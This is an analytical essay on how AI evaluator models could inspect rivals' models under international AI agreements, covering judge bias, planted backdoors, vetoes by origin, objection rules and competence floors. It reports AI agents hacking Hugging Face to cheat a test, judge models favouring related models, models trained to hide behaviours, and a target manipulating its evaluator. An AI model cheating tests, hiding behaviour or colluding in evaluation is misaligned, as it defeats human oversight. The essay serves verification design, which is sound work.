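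Clear criteria do not fully remove the bias either. Pombal and colleagues gave twelve judge models pass-or-fail questions that a computer program could settle, such as whether code passed a test. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. It was also the most accurate of the twelve, correct on 97 per cent of the tests, so a rule based only on relative bias would have excluded it. On a second set of objective questions, most judges favoured their own output, but the effect was statistically significant for only two.

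Evaluator models differ in whether they favour models from their own family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Qwen judge was slightly harder on its own family than other judges were, while Gemma and Llama judges were slightly easier on theirs. An inspectorate can test for this kind of bias, which also depends on the pairing, because the same evaluator model may be lenient with one target and fair to another.

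### Whose objection the evidence supports

Suppose the United States and China have an agreement under which an American evaluator model is due to test a Chinese model, and China objects that the evaluator will be biased. The studies offer little support for this objection, because they mostly show that judge models rate related models too highly. That finding gives China a much better reason to object when an American evaluator tests an American model, especially if both come from the same developer.

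In an invented example, two target models, one related to the evaluator and one not, each break a rule of conduct 40 times, and the agreement tolerates 35 breaches. The evaluator misses 10 per cent of the unrelated model's breaches and 15 per cent of the related model's, so it reports 36 for the unrelated model, which fails, and 34 for the related model, which passes. This is unfair to the unrelated model's developer, even though the report on its model was the more accurate one. Replacing the evaluator in that developer's test would not correct the mistake, and the inspectorate needs a different evaluator for the related model.

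Other parties therefore have grounds to reject an evaluator model with the same origin as the inspected party. The test-ban treaty applies this idea to people by barring the inspected state's nationals from the inspection team. Nationality is too broad a category for AI models, though. These studies group models by developer or measured similarity, and don't show that a model from one American company favours a model from another because both are American.

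An evaluator that grades a related model generously could also hurt that model's developer. In the network test described earlier, an evaluator that overrated the target model's work would report more successful break-ins, which would count against the developer. Leniency helps a violator when the evaluator judges conduct, such as whether the target model obeyed a restriction or failed a task on purpose. None of the studies of judges tested an evaluator searching for violations of an agreement, so the size of the effect in such a search is unknown.

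An evaluator model could also be biased in how it interacts with its target, since it has to elicit abilities as well as grade them. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that models' bias towards their own family extends from grading to how they treat other AI agents. The paper does not establish that related models would collude, but an evaluator that tested a related model less rigorously would leave weaker evidence for anyone who later checked the grades.

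An inspected party could still reasonably object to a foreign evaluator if tests showed that the evaluator was unusually harsh on that party's models. Models from different countries also differ in political slant, which could matter if the agreement covered propaganda, but would hardly matter when the question is whether a model broke into a network. A false accusation is at least easier to correct than a missed violation, because the evaluator has to cite a transcript that human staff can read.

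### Hidden behaviour planted by the maker

A developer could train an evaluator model to behave well in every ordinary test but differently in a rare situation that only the developer knows. In that situation, the model might hide stolen information in its grades, invent a violation or overlook one. Governments have done comparable things with equipment, including UNSCOM's monitoring network in Iraq.

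Testing provides limited reassurance. Suppose the hidden behaviour appears on one input in a million, and the inspected party tries 10,000 inputs at random. Its chance of seeing the behaviour is about 1 per cent, and the developer can choose a rarer trigger. Examining the weights gives investigators more information, but nobody can yet certify from a large model's weights that it has no hidden behaviour. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluation is immature and that many important properties of AI systems may remain impossible to verify, even if the hardware problems are solved.

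In the US debate about Chinese models, the House committees warned in November 2026 that these models might acquire functions that conventional security evaluations would miss. Uren found the committees' account of specific risks vague, and replied that any AI system may have security problems that are hard to detect, wherever it was made. He is right, and China could therefore raise the same suspicion about an American evaluator.

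But his reply does not settle the worry, because makers have different motives. A rival government that controls or can pressure a developer has more reason to plant something in a model than a neutral country does. When tests cannot settle whether a model is safe, it is rational to consider who built it. Of the four reasons, only this one concerns origin, and it extends to the base model, since later training by another company may not remove what the first developer put there.

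The fear that a foreign evaluator model contains planted behaviour does not by itself entitle a party to refuse every such model. Its rival has the same reason to refuse the party's own models, which could contain a planted instruction to overlook violations. If both sides object, neither side's models can be used. Planted behaviour also does less harm when the system is sealed, its reports are short, and humans check its accusations. The hardest case is an evaluator trained to miss its maker's violations, because a clean report gives the human staff nothing to check. This mainly threatens the other parties, when the maker is the one under inspection.

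### Lack of skill in the party's language or technology

A Chinese developer might argue that an American evaluator model reads Chinese badly or does not understand the software that runs on Chinese chips. The evaluator could then mistake a harmless remark in a transcript for a plan to break the rules, or blame the target model for a fault in an unfamiliar tool.

Existing research on AI judges would not refute the objection that an evaluator might do worse on Chinese transcripts. Awuni and colleagues used only English prompts, and Ansari and colleagues drew their questions from American doctors and kept only English-language consultations.

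An evaluator model's accuracy on one kind of task does not reliably predict its accuracy on another. Pombal and colleagues found that a large Qwen judge was more accurate than Claude Haiku at checking whether answers followed instructions (89 per cent to 81), but less accurate on code (65 per cent to 92).

This is the easiest of the four objections to test. The inspectorate can prepare the same cases in English and Chinese, with the correct grades already known, and compare the evaluator's errors. It can do the same with the two countries' software. The result applies only to the version of the evaluator model that was tested. The model's country of origin is at most a reason to run the test, since an American model may well read Chinese better than a small Chinese one.

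It would also be odd for a violator to make this objection, because an evaluator that misunderstands the transcripts will probably miss violations. The other parties should be the ones to complain. An honest party has a reason to object if the evaluator's mistakes are false accusations. One way to judge whether the objecting party is sincere is to offer a replacement that scores better in that party's language and on its technology. A party that wanted a competent evaluator should accept, and one that refuses needs to give another reason.

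## Whether a party should be able to veto models by origin

Most reasons for rejecting an evaluator model apply to one version of one model, and an inspectorate can check them. But a veto by origin would let the United States refuse every evaluator model from China without showing a fault in any of them, and China could do the same to American models. Governments may still ask for this right, and they would have some good arguments for it.

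### Getting states to sign

An agreement on AI needs the consent of the governments it would restrict, and some might refuse to sign without a veto by origin. The American lawmakers who want Chinese models out of federal systems are unlikely to welcome one into OpenAI's data centres. Chinese officials would presumably object to an American model examining DeepSeek's work. A veto may be worth granting if the two countries would not accept any inspections without it.

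Daley argues in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that better monitoring can also make it harder to agree on limits to the computing power used to train AI. Analysis that can detect a banned training run can also reveal how a laboratory works. A state that fears this restricts what the monitors see, which leaves the other side less certain and makes it ask for more access. For the same reason, a government might sign an evaluation agreement only if it could refuse the most capable evaluator.

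But the other side also has to sign. Daley recalls that in early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Each government had based its number on how much uncertainty it could accept, not on a technical expert's figure, and they also disagreed about procedures and wording. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection.

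A veto by origin could cause the same problem. If China could reject every American evaluator model, US senators might conclude that the remaining evaluators would never catch a Chinese violation, and vote against the treaty. So a veto helps secure an agreement only if the remaining inspections still satisfy the other parties. Weak inspections can even be worse than none if clean reports make governments less vigilant.

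States have sometimes accepted much less control over who inspects them, as Russia and the United States did under New START. That precedent is encouraging but limited, because New START inspectors were escorted when they looked at missiles, whereas an evaluator model may need direct access to a developer's weights. A government could reasonably want more say over which model gets that access.

### Developers choose their evaluators today

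AI developers now have more control than a veto would give them, because they largely choose who tests their models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes inviting outside experts to test its models. Even a government institute depends on the developer for access. The UK's AI Security Institute found a way around the safeguards of GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not check the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

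Developers promised outside evaluators more access in September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

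Anthropic's first choice was the consulting company Accenture, whose work it will fund directly, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter asking for evaluators that have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture does not meet that standard because it has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

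METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, got unusually good terms from Anthropic in October. Six of its employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit with less access, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

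The right to redact can limit outside scrutiny of an evaluation. In November METR published a separate study, which Anthropic had invited, and found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the company had "redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. Both reasons are plausible, but readers can't verify them.

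OpenAI's programme is narrower. On 16 November the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it has not approved in advance. None of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal messaging system, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

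METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour (behaviour the developer did not intend) at OpenAI. OpenAI agreed to a study of its largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, as the blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A limit like this can have the same effect as a veto, because METR, however skilled, cannot find a problem in a training run it is not allowed to examine. An agreement that banned vetoes but let the inspected party set the scope of each test would achieve very little.

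Recent commitments and laws leave the choice of evaluator with the developers. In the White House accord of 29 September, six American technology companies promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The accord is voluntary and sets up no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. OpenAI has presented its four assessors as part of keeping this promise.

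A law that the governor of Illinois signed on 6 July 2026 requires large AI developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). In *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the law firm Latham & Watkins calls it the first American law of its kind. But the developer still hires the auditor, and auditing legal compliance is different from searching for abilities that a model may be hiding.

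A developer that picks its own evaluator can avoid the best one without refusing anybody. If an inspectorate proposed the evaluators instead, a party would have to object openly to avoid one. Such an agreement would therefore be stricter than current practice even if it allowed vetoes by origin. Developers would also lose much of their control over who evaluates them, so they will probably lobby for a veto whether or not they have anything to hide.

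### Findings that a government can dismiss

If an American model reported that a Chinese developer had broken the agreement, Beijing could call the report American propaganda, and governments with no means of checking might believe Beijing. Daley similarly argues that experts who assess a monitoring system cannot give the parties any shared assurance if the parties do not trust the panel or how it describes its results. With a veto by origin, the accused party would at least have accepted the evaluator beforehand.

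People in the United States already argue about evaluators' connections in this way. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Outsiders can follow this kind of dispute more easily than one about test results, though neither statement shows whether METR's findings are correct.

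METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies including Anthropic and OpenAI give it access and free tokens for using their models. The tokens raise a concern separate from money, because the leniency towards related models described earlier could affect the result if an evaluator used a company's model to read transcripts from the same company.

Finding a violation takes much more skill than confirming one, which is the best reply to the argument about credibility. Once the evaluator model has found a break-in, experts from other countries can read the transcript and rerun the task. If the transcript is too sensitive to leave the sealed data centre, a second evaluator model from another country can check it there. Beijing would then have to explain the break-in even if it dismissed the American model.

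A report that finds no problems offers nothing similar to check. If China vetoed all American evaluators and a Chinese evaluator then cleared a Chinese model, the United States would have no reason to believe the result. Credibility is therefore a better argument for using evaluators from both countries in the same inspection than for letting either country veto the other's.

### Hidden behaviour that testing may miss

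A government could also argue that tests of a rival's model may never reveal a behaviour its maker planted. Recent research gives this argument considerable support.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often an AI auditor discovers planted behaviours. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, so that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They then trained the models not to confess when asked.

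The auditor was built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. In each attempt, it questioned a target model at length and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The attempt counted as a success if any guess was right. The auditor made 16 attempts for each combination of target model and tool set. Using only ordinary conversation, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts.

Better tools helped on some models. The most successful tool used a second AI model to write many varied texts for the target to continue, outside the usual conversation format. It raised the success rate to 58 per cent overall, and to more than 80 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It helped much less on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour, and most of the benefit disappeared when those models had also gone through the tougher of two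 kinds of training against confessing.

Current models are much more capable than Claude Haiku 4.5, and an auditor built on one of them would probably find more. But some of these behaviours appeared in ordinary conversation, and a government could train its model to show a behaviour only in response to a secret trigger. It could also use the training methods that made behaviours hardest to find. An inspected party that tested a rival's evaluator model carefully and found nothing would therefore still have good reason to worry.

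A veto would only move this risk to the other parties. If the inspectorate replaced a rejected American evaluator model with a Chinese one, the United States, rather than China, would have to worry about planted behaviour. A model from a neutral country would address both countries' worries, if a good enough one existed.

### How much skill a veto would remove

American companies make most of the strongest models, and most of their closest competitors are Chinese. If the two countries vetoed each other's evaluators, and neither trusted the other's models to inspect the companies that made them, the inspectorate would need models from a third country. Other countries have capable developers, such as Mistral in France, but their models are weaker than the leading ones. China might also consider France too close to the United States, much as Iran objected to inspectors from three European states.

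Neutral evaluators are even scarcer because the definition of origin includes the base model. An evaluator that a Swiss university built from Alibaba's Qwen would have a Chinese origin, and one built from Llama would have an American one. Only a model that a third country trained from scratch would avoid both vetoes, and few countries can afford to train a large one.

It is harder to say how much skill the inspectorate would lose. General benchmark scores are a weak guide because they measure how well a model solves problems, not how well it finds what another model is hiding. Pombal and colleagues compared Qwen with Claude Haiku and found that even grading skill varies by task.

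An evaluator's performance also depends on its tools. In experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, the same auditor's success rate ranged from 22.3 to 58 per cent with different tools. The lowest rate came with a tool that altered the target model's internal activity to make it more honest, and the auditor did better with ordinary conversation. An inspectorate that lost its best evaluator model might therefore recover some of the loss by giving the replacement better tools.

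It probably could not recover all of it, because the auditor also has to use the tools well. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools turned up useful evidence but did not help, because the auditor used them too little, could not separate the evidence from noise, or failed to work out what the evidence meant. A weaker model would presumably make these mistakes more often. But the figures come from a single auditor model, so they don't measure how much worse a replacement from another country would be.

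*Beyond Jailbreaking* (2025) found less difference between models on a simpler job, scoring how much private information another model has leaked in conversation. It compared its AI auditor's scores with those of two auditors built on other models, Google's Gemma and Mistral Small, using 2,000 scores from each. The Gemma auditor gave exactly the same score as the original 68 per cent of the time, and the Mistral auditor 69.5 per cent. Counting scores up to three points apart as agreement raised these figures to 83.6 and 87.8 per cent.

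The French model thus agreed with the original auditor slightly more often than the American one did. All three auditors could make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't establish accuracy, and scoring a leak is easier than investigating a model that hides its behaviour. Still, an inspectorate might be able to replace a vetoed model for routine grading with little loss. It would probably lose more in elicitation and investigation, where the evaluator has to think of what to try next.

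### What four inspections would miss

A small difference in skill can matter a great deal over several inspections. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the best evaluator model finds a certain violation with probability 0.8, and the model that replaces it after a veto finds it with probability 0.4. If four inspections are independent, the chance that all of them miss the violation is

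0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016 for the best evaluator, and

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13 for the replacement.

Over four inspections, the best evaluator would miss the violator once in 625 cases, and the replacement about once in eight. A supporter of the veto might answer that AI inspections are cheap, so the inspectorate can run more of them. At these rates, 13 inspections by the replacement would catch the violator at least as often as four by the best evaluator.

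That answer works only if the inspections are independent, which repeated tests by one model are not. An evaluator that misses a violation because it does not try a certain approach will probably not try it next time either. In the extreme case, the weaker model always finds two of five equally common kinds of violation and never finds the other three. Its success rate is still 0.4, but its chance of missing a violation stays at 0.6 however many inspections it runs. The true chance of a miss after four inspections would lie between 0.13 and 0.6 for the weaker model, and between 0.0016 and 0.2 for the stronger one.

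In the *AuditBench* results, for example, an auditor using ordinary conversation identified a hidden behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. Its success rate across the two behaviours was 60 per cent. Four independent attempts at that rate would all fail about 2.5 per cent of the time. But if the two behaviours are equally likely and the inspectorate does not know which one it faces, the chance of four failures is about 15 per cent. Nearly all of that chance comes from cases where the behaviour is deference, which this auditor usually misses.

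Sheshadri and colleagues also gave the auditor transcripts from Petri, a tool that holds long, probing conversations with a model. The auditor then did slightly worse overall, at 30.9 per cent, but it identified deference in 41 of 64 attempts. Four attempts using ordinary conversation would all miss deference about 29 per cent of the time. Replacing two of them with attempts that used Petri would reduce this to about 7 per cent, assuming that attempts on the same behaviour are otherwise independent.

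An inspectorate benefits from evaluators with different weaknesses, even if some are less capable on average. This counts against a veto by origin, which could remove every evaluator with a particular strength. A weaker Chinese or French model may also be worth adding to a strong American one. However, a different origin does not guarantee different weaknesses, since Goel and colleagues found that capable models increasingly make the same mistakes.

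### What a veto reveals about the party that uses it

A party that is breaking the agreement has a reason to reject the evaluator most likely to catch it. If honest parties rarely rejected evaluators, a rejection would be a useful warning. Iran's removal of enrichment experts was hard to interpret because Iran also had political reasons to reject French and German inspectors. A veto by origin would give every party a political reason to reject evaluators, which would make rejections harder to interpret.

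In a second example with invented numbers, 100 of 1,000 planned inspections involve a party that is violating the agreement, so the chance of a violation is 10 per cent before anything else is known. Violators reject the best evaluator 90 per cent of the time. The table compares an agreement under which honest parties reject it 30 per cent of the time with one under which they reject it 80 per cent of the time.

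| | Honest parties reject it 30% of the time | Honest parties reject it 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections by violators | 90 | 90 |
| Rejections by honest parties | 270 | 720 |
| Chance that a party rejecting it is a violator | 90 / 360 = 25% | 90 / 810 ≈ 11% |
| Chance that a party accepting it is a violator | 10 / 640 ≈ 1.6% | 10 / 190 ≈ 5.3% |

When honest parties seldom reject the best evaluator, a rejection raises the probability of a violation from 10 to 25 per cent. That might justify a closer look but not an accusation, since three out of four parties that reject it are still honest. When honest parties reject it routinely, a rejection raises the probability only to 11 per cent. Accepting the evaluator is also weaker evidence of honesty in that case.

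Routine vetoes by origin therefore make dishonest ones harder to detect. If the United States refused all Chinese models as a matter of policy, and China refused all American ones, nobody could tell which refusals were meant to hide a violation. An honest government might veto because of domestic politics or because its rival had done so first, and each such veto would make a violator's veto look less suspicious.

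The best evaluator would also be used mostly where it was least needed. In the first column of the table it carries out 640 inspections, and only 10 of them involve a violator. Using the detection rates from the previous example, a single inspection of a violator succeeds on average with probability

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.44.

The inspectorate would catch violators only slightly more often than it would with the weaker model alone. This is true however often honest parties use the veto.

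A violator might accept the best evaluator more often to avoid suspicion, which would help the inspectorate. If violators rejected it only 30 per cent of the time, as honest parties do, a rejection would not be evidence of a violation, but the chance of detection would rise to 0.68. Violators have a reason to accept it more often only if a rejection has consequences, such as an extra inspection, so an unconditional right to veto by origin removes that reason.

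The veto's defenders can fairly reply that rejecting models by origin is cruder than what Iran did. Iran could remove particular experts and keep their less experienced colleagues, whereas a country that vetoes American models excludes the weak ones along with the strong. It might also have to declare its veto when it joins the agreement, perhaps years before it decides whether to cheat, so the veto would be weak evidence of its intentions. But the veto would still weaken inspections of that country from the first day, and a government that joined while planning to cheat would know which country's models to exclude.

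An agreement should not include a general right to veto evaluator models by origin. Fear of planted behaviour is a good reason for a government to refuse to rely on a rival's model alone, but it does not justify excluding that model from a sealed inspection that also uses others. If an important state will not join without such a veto, the other parties have to decide whether the remaining evaluators would be good enough. Before signing, they should test those evaluators on models with known violations.

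## Rules that would keep objections from blocking verification

Even if parties couldn't veto evaluator models by origin, they could still object to individual models, and a determined party could use those objections to stop an inspection. The closest existing draft rule is *Article X* of the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by two of MIRI's leaders, and it concerns human officials.

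### A team that both sides must approve

Under Article X, a party that suspects another of dangerous AI work can ask for a challenge inspection. If a majority of the treaty's Executive Council agrees, the suspected state must open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles that leave it. No state has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year, though the Council can change that limit by majority vote.

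The inspectors are officials of the treaty's inspectorate, and both the inspected party and the party that requested the inspection must have approved them. The inspectorate is supposed to work with the parties to keep lists of approved inspectors. Giving the requesting party a say makes sense because it can keep out anyone likely to be lenient with the inspected party. But the article sets no deadline for approving a name, requires no reason for refusing one, and provides no remedy if the two parties' lists do not overlap. The Council can also propose an inspection based on its own analysts' work, and the article does not specify whose approval then replaces the requesting party's.

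These gaps might not matter much with human inspectors, because several hundred officials from dozens of countries would probably include some whom both sides could accept. The supply of evaluator models is much smaller. A pool might contain twelve, with five from the United States, four from China and one each from France, South Korea and Canada. If the United States called for an inspection in China and neither country approved the other's models, only three would remain, all from countries that China might consider too close to the United States. If China refused those as well, the inspectorate would get into the site on time but have no evaluator to run there. It could send human officials, but they would have to review thousands of transcripts without a model's help.

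### Settling the pool before an inspection

An inspectorate can avoid a dispute during those 24 hours by agreeing on a pool of evaluators in advance. It would propose each model to all parties, and a party that did not object within, say, 30 days would count as having accepted it. The Additional Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention already treat silence as acceptance of human inspectors. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's regulator, does the same in its rules for choosing arbitrators, the private judges who settle disputes outside court. Under *13404. Striking and Ranking Arbitrators*, a party has 20 days to return its list of preferences, and if it misses the deadline, FINRA proceeds as though it had no objections or preferences.

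A party could get around a pool of evaluators approved in advance by accepting old models and objecting to every new one. After two years the pool might still contain ten evaluators, none of them able to evaluate the latest target models. Each approval should therefore expire, perhaps after a year, so that outdated models don't make the pool look adequate. A party might also try to fill the pool with weak models of its own, which is a reason to test every model before it enters.

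Deemed acceptance prevents a party from blocking a model by not replying, but the party can still refuse on the last permitted day. The party could also dispute when the period began by claiming that the inspectorate's documents on the model were incomplete. To avoid this dispute, the agreement could start the period on the day the inspectorate makes the model available for examination, even if no one examines it.

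Once the inspectorate announces an inspection, the inspected party should lose the right to object, as it does under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Otherwise it could wait to see which evaluator was coming and remove it. Under Article X, however, the Executive Council votes before the inspection begins, so a suspect with a seat or an ally on the Council would learn of the request before the announcement. The ban on objections should therefore begin when a party files the request. Objections made before then should take effect only after a delay, as they do for chemical weapons inspectors, so that a suspect who hears a rumour of an inspection cannot remove the evaluator in time.

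A strict ban on late objections could be unfair if someone discovered a serious flaw in the evaluator the night before the test. The inspectorate could run the test anyway and keep the result sealed inside the data centre until a reviewer had considered the flaw. If the reviewer agreed with the inspected party, the inspectorate would erase the result and repeat the test with another evaluator.

No rule on objections would stop a party from claiming that its data centre had lost power on the day of the test. The agreement should treat an unexplained technical failure of that kind as a refusal of access.

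### A limited number of unexplained objections

A government may have a serious suspicion that it cannot prove, especially about behaviour that a rival has planted in a model. It makes sense to allow each party a few objections without reasons, a practice long used in commercial arbitration. Under FINRA's *12402. Cases with One Arbitrator*, each party may strike up to four names from a list for any reason, as long as at least six remain, and then ranks the rest.

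These numbers imply a list of ten. If two parties each strike four different names, two arbitrators are left. If *k* parties may each strike *c* names from a pool of *N*, at least *N* − *kc* names remain. Three parties striking four names each could empty the list of ten, since 10 − 12 is less than zero. An AI agreement with dozens of members could not let every member strike names from a common pool, because a few allies could empty it. A party's objections should apply only to inspections in which it is the inspected or the requesting party.

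The American Arbitration Association (AAA) usually sets no such cap, so parties may strike any names they like. Under the AAA's fee schedule for its list service, parties who strike every name get no refund but can pay for more names. Two companies in a dispute can accept this because both eventually need a decision, but a state that is violating an agreement would be happy never to get one.

Arbitration bodies often combine the parties' rankings to choose an arbitrator. American Health Law Association's *Arbitrator Selection Process* gives an example with five candidates, in which one party ranks Smith first and the other ranks Smith second. Smith's combined score of 3 is the lowest of the five, so Smith is appointed. JAMS, another American arbitration provider, also appoints the candidate with the best combined ranking, according to Daily Journal's *A look inside strike lists and how arbitrators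 are selected*.

The method works well when both sides want a competent evaluator. In the invented example below, the requesting party ranks five evaluators from best to worst, and a party with something to hide ranks them in the opposite order.

| Evaluator | Violations it finds | Requesting party's rank | Violator's rank | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 75% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
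| C | 70% | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| D | 60% | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| E | 40% | 5 | 1 | 6 |

All five candidates tie. The American Health Law Association breaks ties by choosing the candidate whom the parties ranked most similarly, which here is C. If each side could first strike one name, A and E would go and C would still win. A violator therefore cannot get the worst evaluator on the list, but it can avoid the best. That matters less if every model on the list is good, because the middle one will then be good enough.

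An inspectorate also has less need than a court to narrow the candidates to one. It can run every evaluator left after the objections, so the strikes are more useful to it than the rankings.

The obvious way to abuse a capped right is to reject the most capable models, since the cap limits how many evaluators the inspectorate loses but not how much skill. In the table, a party with three strikes could remove A, B and C and reduce the best available detection rate from 80 to 60 per cent.

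The cap's effect also depends on what one strike covers. If a strike covers only an exact version, a developer could use up the other party's strikes by resubmitting slightly retrained models. If it covers everything a developer will ever make, three or four strikes could amount to a veto by origin. A reasonable compromise is for a strike to last one year and cover the version in the pool and any later version that the same developer trains from it.

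### Objections that need a reason

A party that has used up its free objections should still be able to object for cause, by giving a reason a neutral reviewer can check. It might show from the inspectorate's logs that the evaluator tried to send out confidential data, or from test results that it makes too many false accusations when it reads Chinese. Under this rule, a government could not remove an evaluator to retaliate for other governments' criticism, as Iran seems to have done with enrichment inspectors in 2023.

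A party could file one complaint after another, so the reviewer needs a short deadline, perhaps 14 days. The evaluator should keep working during the review unless there is evidence of a leak. A party that files a baseless complaint could lose one of its free objections for the following year.

The parties might disagree about who is neutral, and if they had to choose a reviewer for each case, a party could block the review by rejecting every candidate. They should appoint a standing panel when they sign the agreement and let an outside authority fill any vacancy, much as safeguards agreements let the President of the International Court of Justice name a missing arbitrator. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, suggest that assessors from third states might get somewhat more access to private code and data because they are politically neutral.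 The panel would need that access because much of the evidence would be logs that neither side wanted the other to read.

A more inventive violator could manufacture a reason to reject an evaluator. It might train its target model to produce text that manipulates the evaluator into attempting something forbidden, such as opening an outside connection, and then present the log as proof of espionage. The reviewer would therefore have to read what the target model wrote just before the incident. Even if the target provoked it, the incident would reveal a real weakness in the evaluator. The inspectorate should repair that weakness, but the violator should not get to choose a weaker evaluator as a replacement.

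### A substitute that is good enough

Some objections will succeed, so the inspectorate should have a substitute ready for each important evaluator. The substitute should come from a different developer and, if possible, a different country, because a single objection might otherwise remove both. The IAEA apparently had nobody comparable to send when Iran removed the agency's enrichment experts. An inspectorate that runs AI models can store a spare at little cost, as long as someone has made one that is good enough.

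To find out whether a substitute is good enough, the inspectorate can use planted violations, which are test cases where it knows what is hidden. It would then apply a competence floor, a minimum score that the best remaining evaluator must reach. As an illustration, suppose the best evaluator finds 80 per cent of the planted violations, and the agreement sets the floor at 90 per cent of the best score:

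0.90 × 80% = 72%.

China objects to this evaluator, but the best one left scores 60 per cent, below the floor of 72 per cent, so the objection is suspended. The original evaluator keeps working until the inspectorate has a substitute that meets the floor, and then it must be withdrawn. China can still object, but doing so cannot reduce the inspectorate's skill by more than a tenth.

The inspectorate needs enough test cases to be sure that the difference is not luck. A common standard is a test that would see a difference between two equally good models only 5 per cent of the time, and would detect a real difference of the stated size 80 per cent of the time. The number of cases for each model is then approximately

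(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 79.

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the two error rates. The middle term measures how much the results vary by chance. On average, the better model would find about 63 of the 79 violations and the weaker one about 47.

Smaller differences take many more cases to detect. Telling 80 per cent from 72 per cent by the same method requires about 443 cases for each model, and a party could exploit a shorter test. With 79 cases, a substitute that finds 66 per cent of violations has about a 15 per cent chance of scoring 72 per cent or more by luck. If the objecting party may propose five such models, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 56 per cent. The inspectorate should limit the number of attempts or use several hundred cases. With 443 cases, a model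 that finds 66 per cent would have less than a 1 per cent chance of passing.

An average score can also hide a weakness. A substitute that found 95 per cent of two kinds of violation, 90 per cent of a third and only 20 per cent of a fourth would average 75 per cent and pass, but a violator who knew about the weakness would commit the fourth kind. The floor should apply separately to each important kind of violation, even though testing just four kinds with 79 cases each would take 316 cases.

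The test also needs transcripts without violations, because an evaluator that flagged every transcript would find all the planted violations and still be useless. The inspectorate should set a maximum false-alarm rate, which also protects honest parties.

Two mediocre evaluators may together be good enough. If each finds 60 per cent of violations and their misses are independent, at least one of them finds

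1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%.

If both substitutes miss exactly the same cases, the figure stays at 60 per cent. The inspectorate can find the combined figure by running both on the same planted violations and scoring them together. Some objections that would fail with only one substitute could then succeed.

A relative floor, set at 90 per cent of the best score, falls when the best evaluator leaves the pool. If the developer withdraws a model that scored 80 per cent, perhaps under pressure from its government, and the best remaining score is 60 per cent, the floor drops from 72 to 54 and evaluators that used to fail now pass. The inspectorate should hold its own copies of the weights and base the floor on the highest score that any evaluator has achieved on comparable cases. It also needs an absolute minimum in case even the highest score is poor.

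### Who writes the planted violations

Whoever writes the cases has a lot of power over which evaluators pass. If American experts wrote them all, China could reasonably suspect that American models had been trained on them. The inspectorate's staff could write the cases instead, but every staff member would also come from some country, and they might lack experience of how a leading developer would cheat.

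A mixed set of test cases is probably best. Each side would contribute cases, the inspectorate would add its own, and the test would use a random selection of them. The inspectorate would also report separate scores for each contributor's cases. An American evaluator that found 95 per cent of the American cases and 65 per cent of the Chinese ones would average 80 per cent, but the gap would suggest that someone had leaked the American cases or made them too easy. No government will contribute its cleverest method of hiding a violation, so the set will always underrepresent the hardest cases.

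Some test cases are easy to make, such as a transcript with a forbidden act buried in it. Others require a target model trained to hide an ability. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models with hidden behaviours for one research project, so an inspectorate with government funding could plausibly make several hundred.

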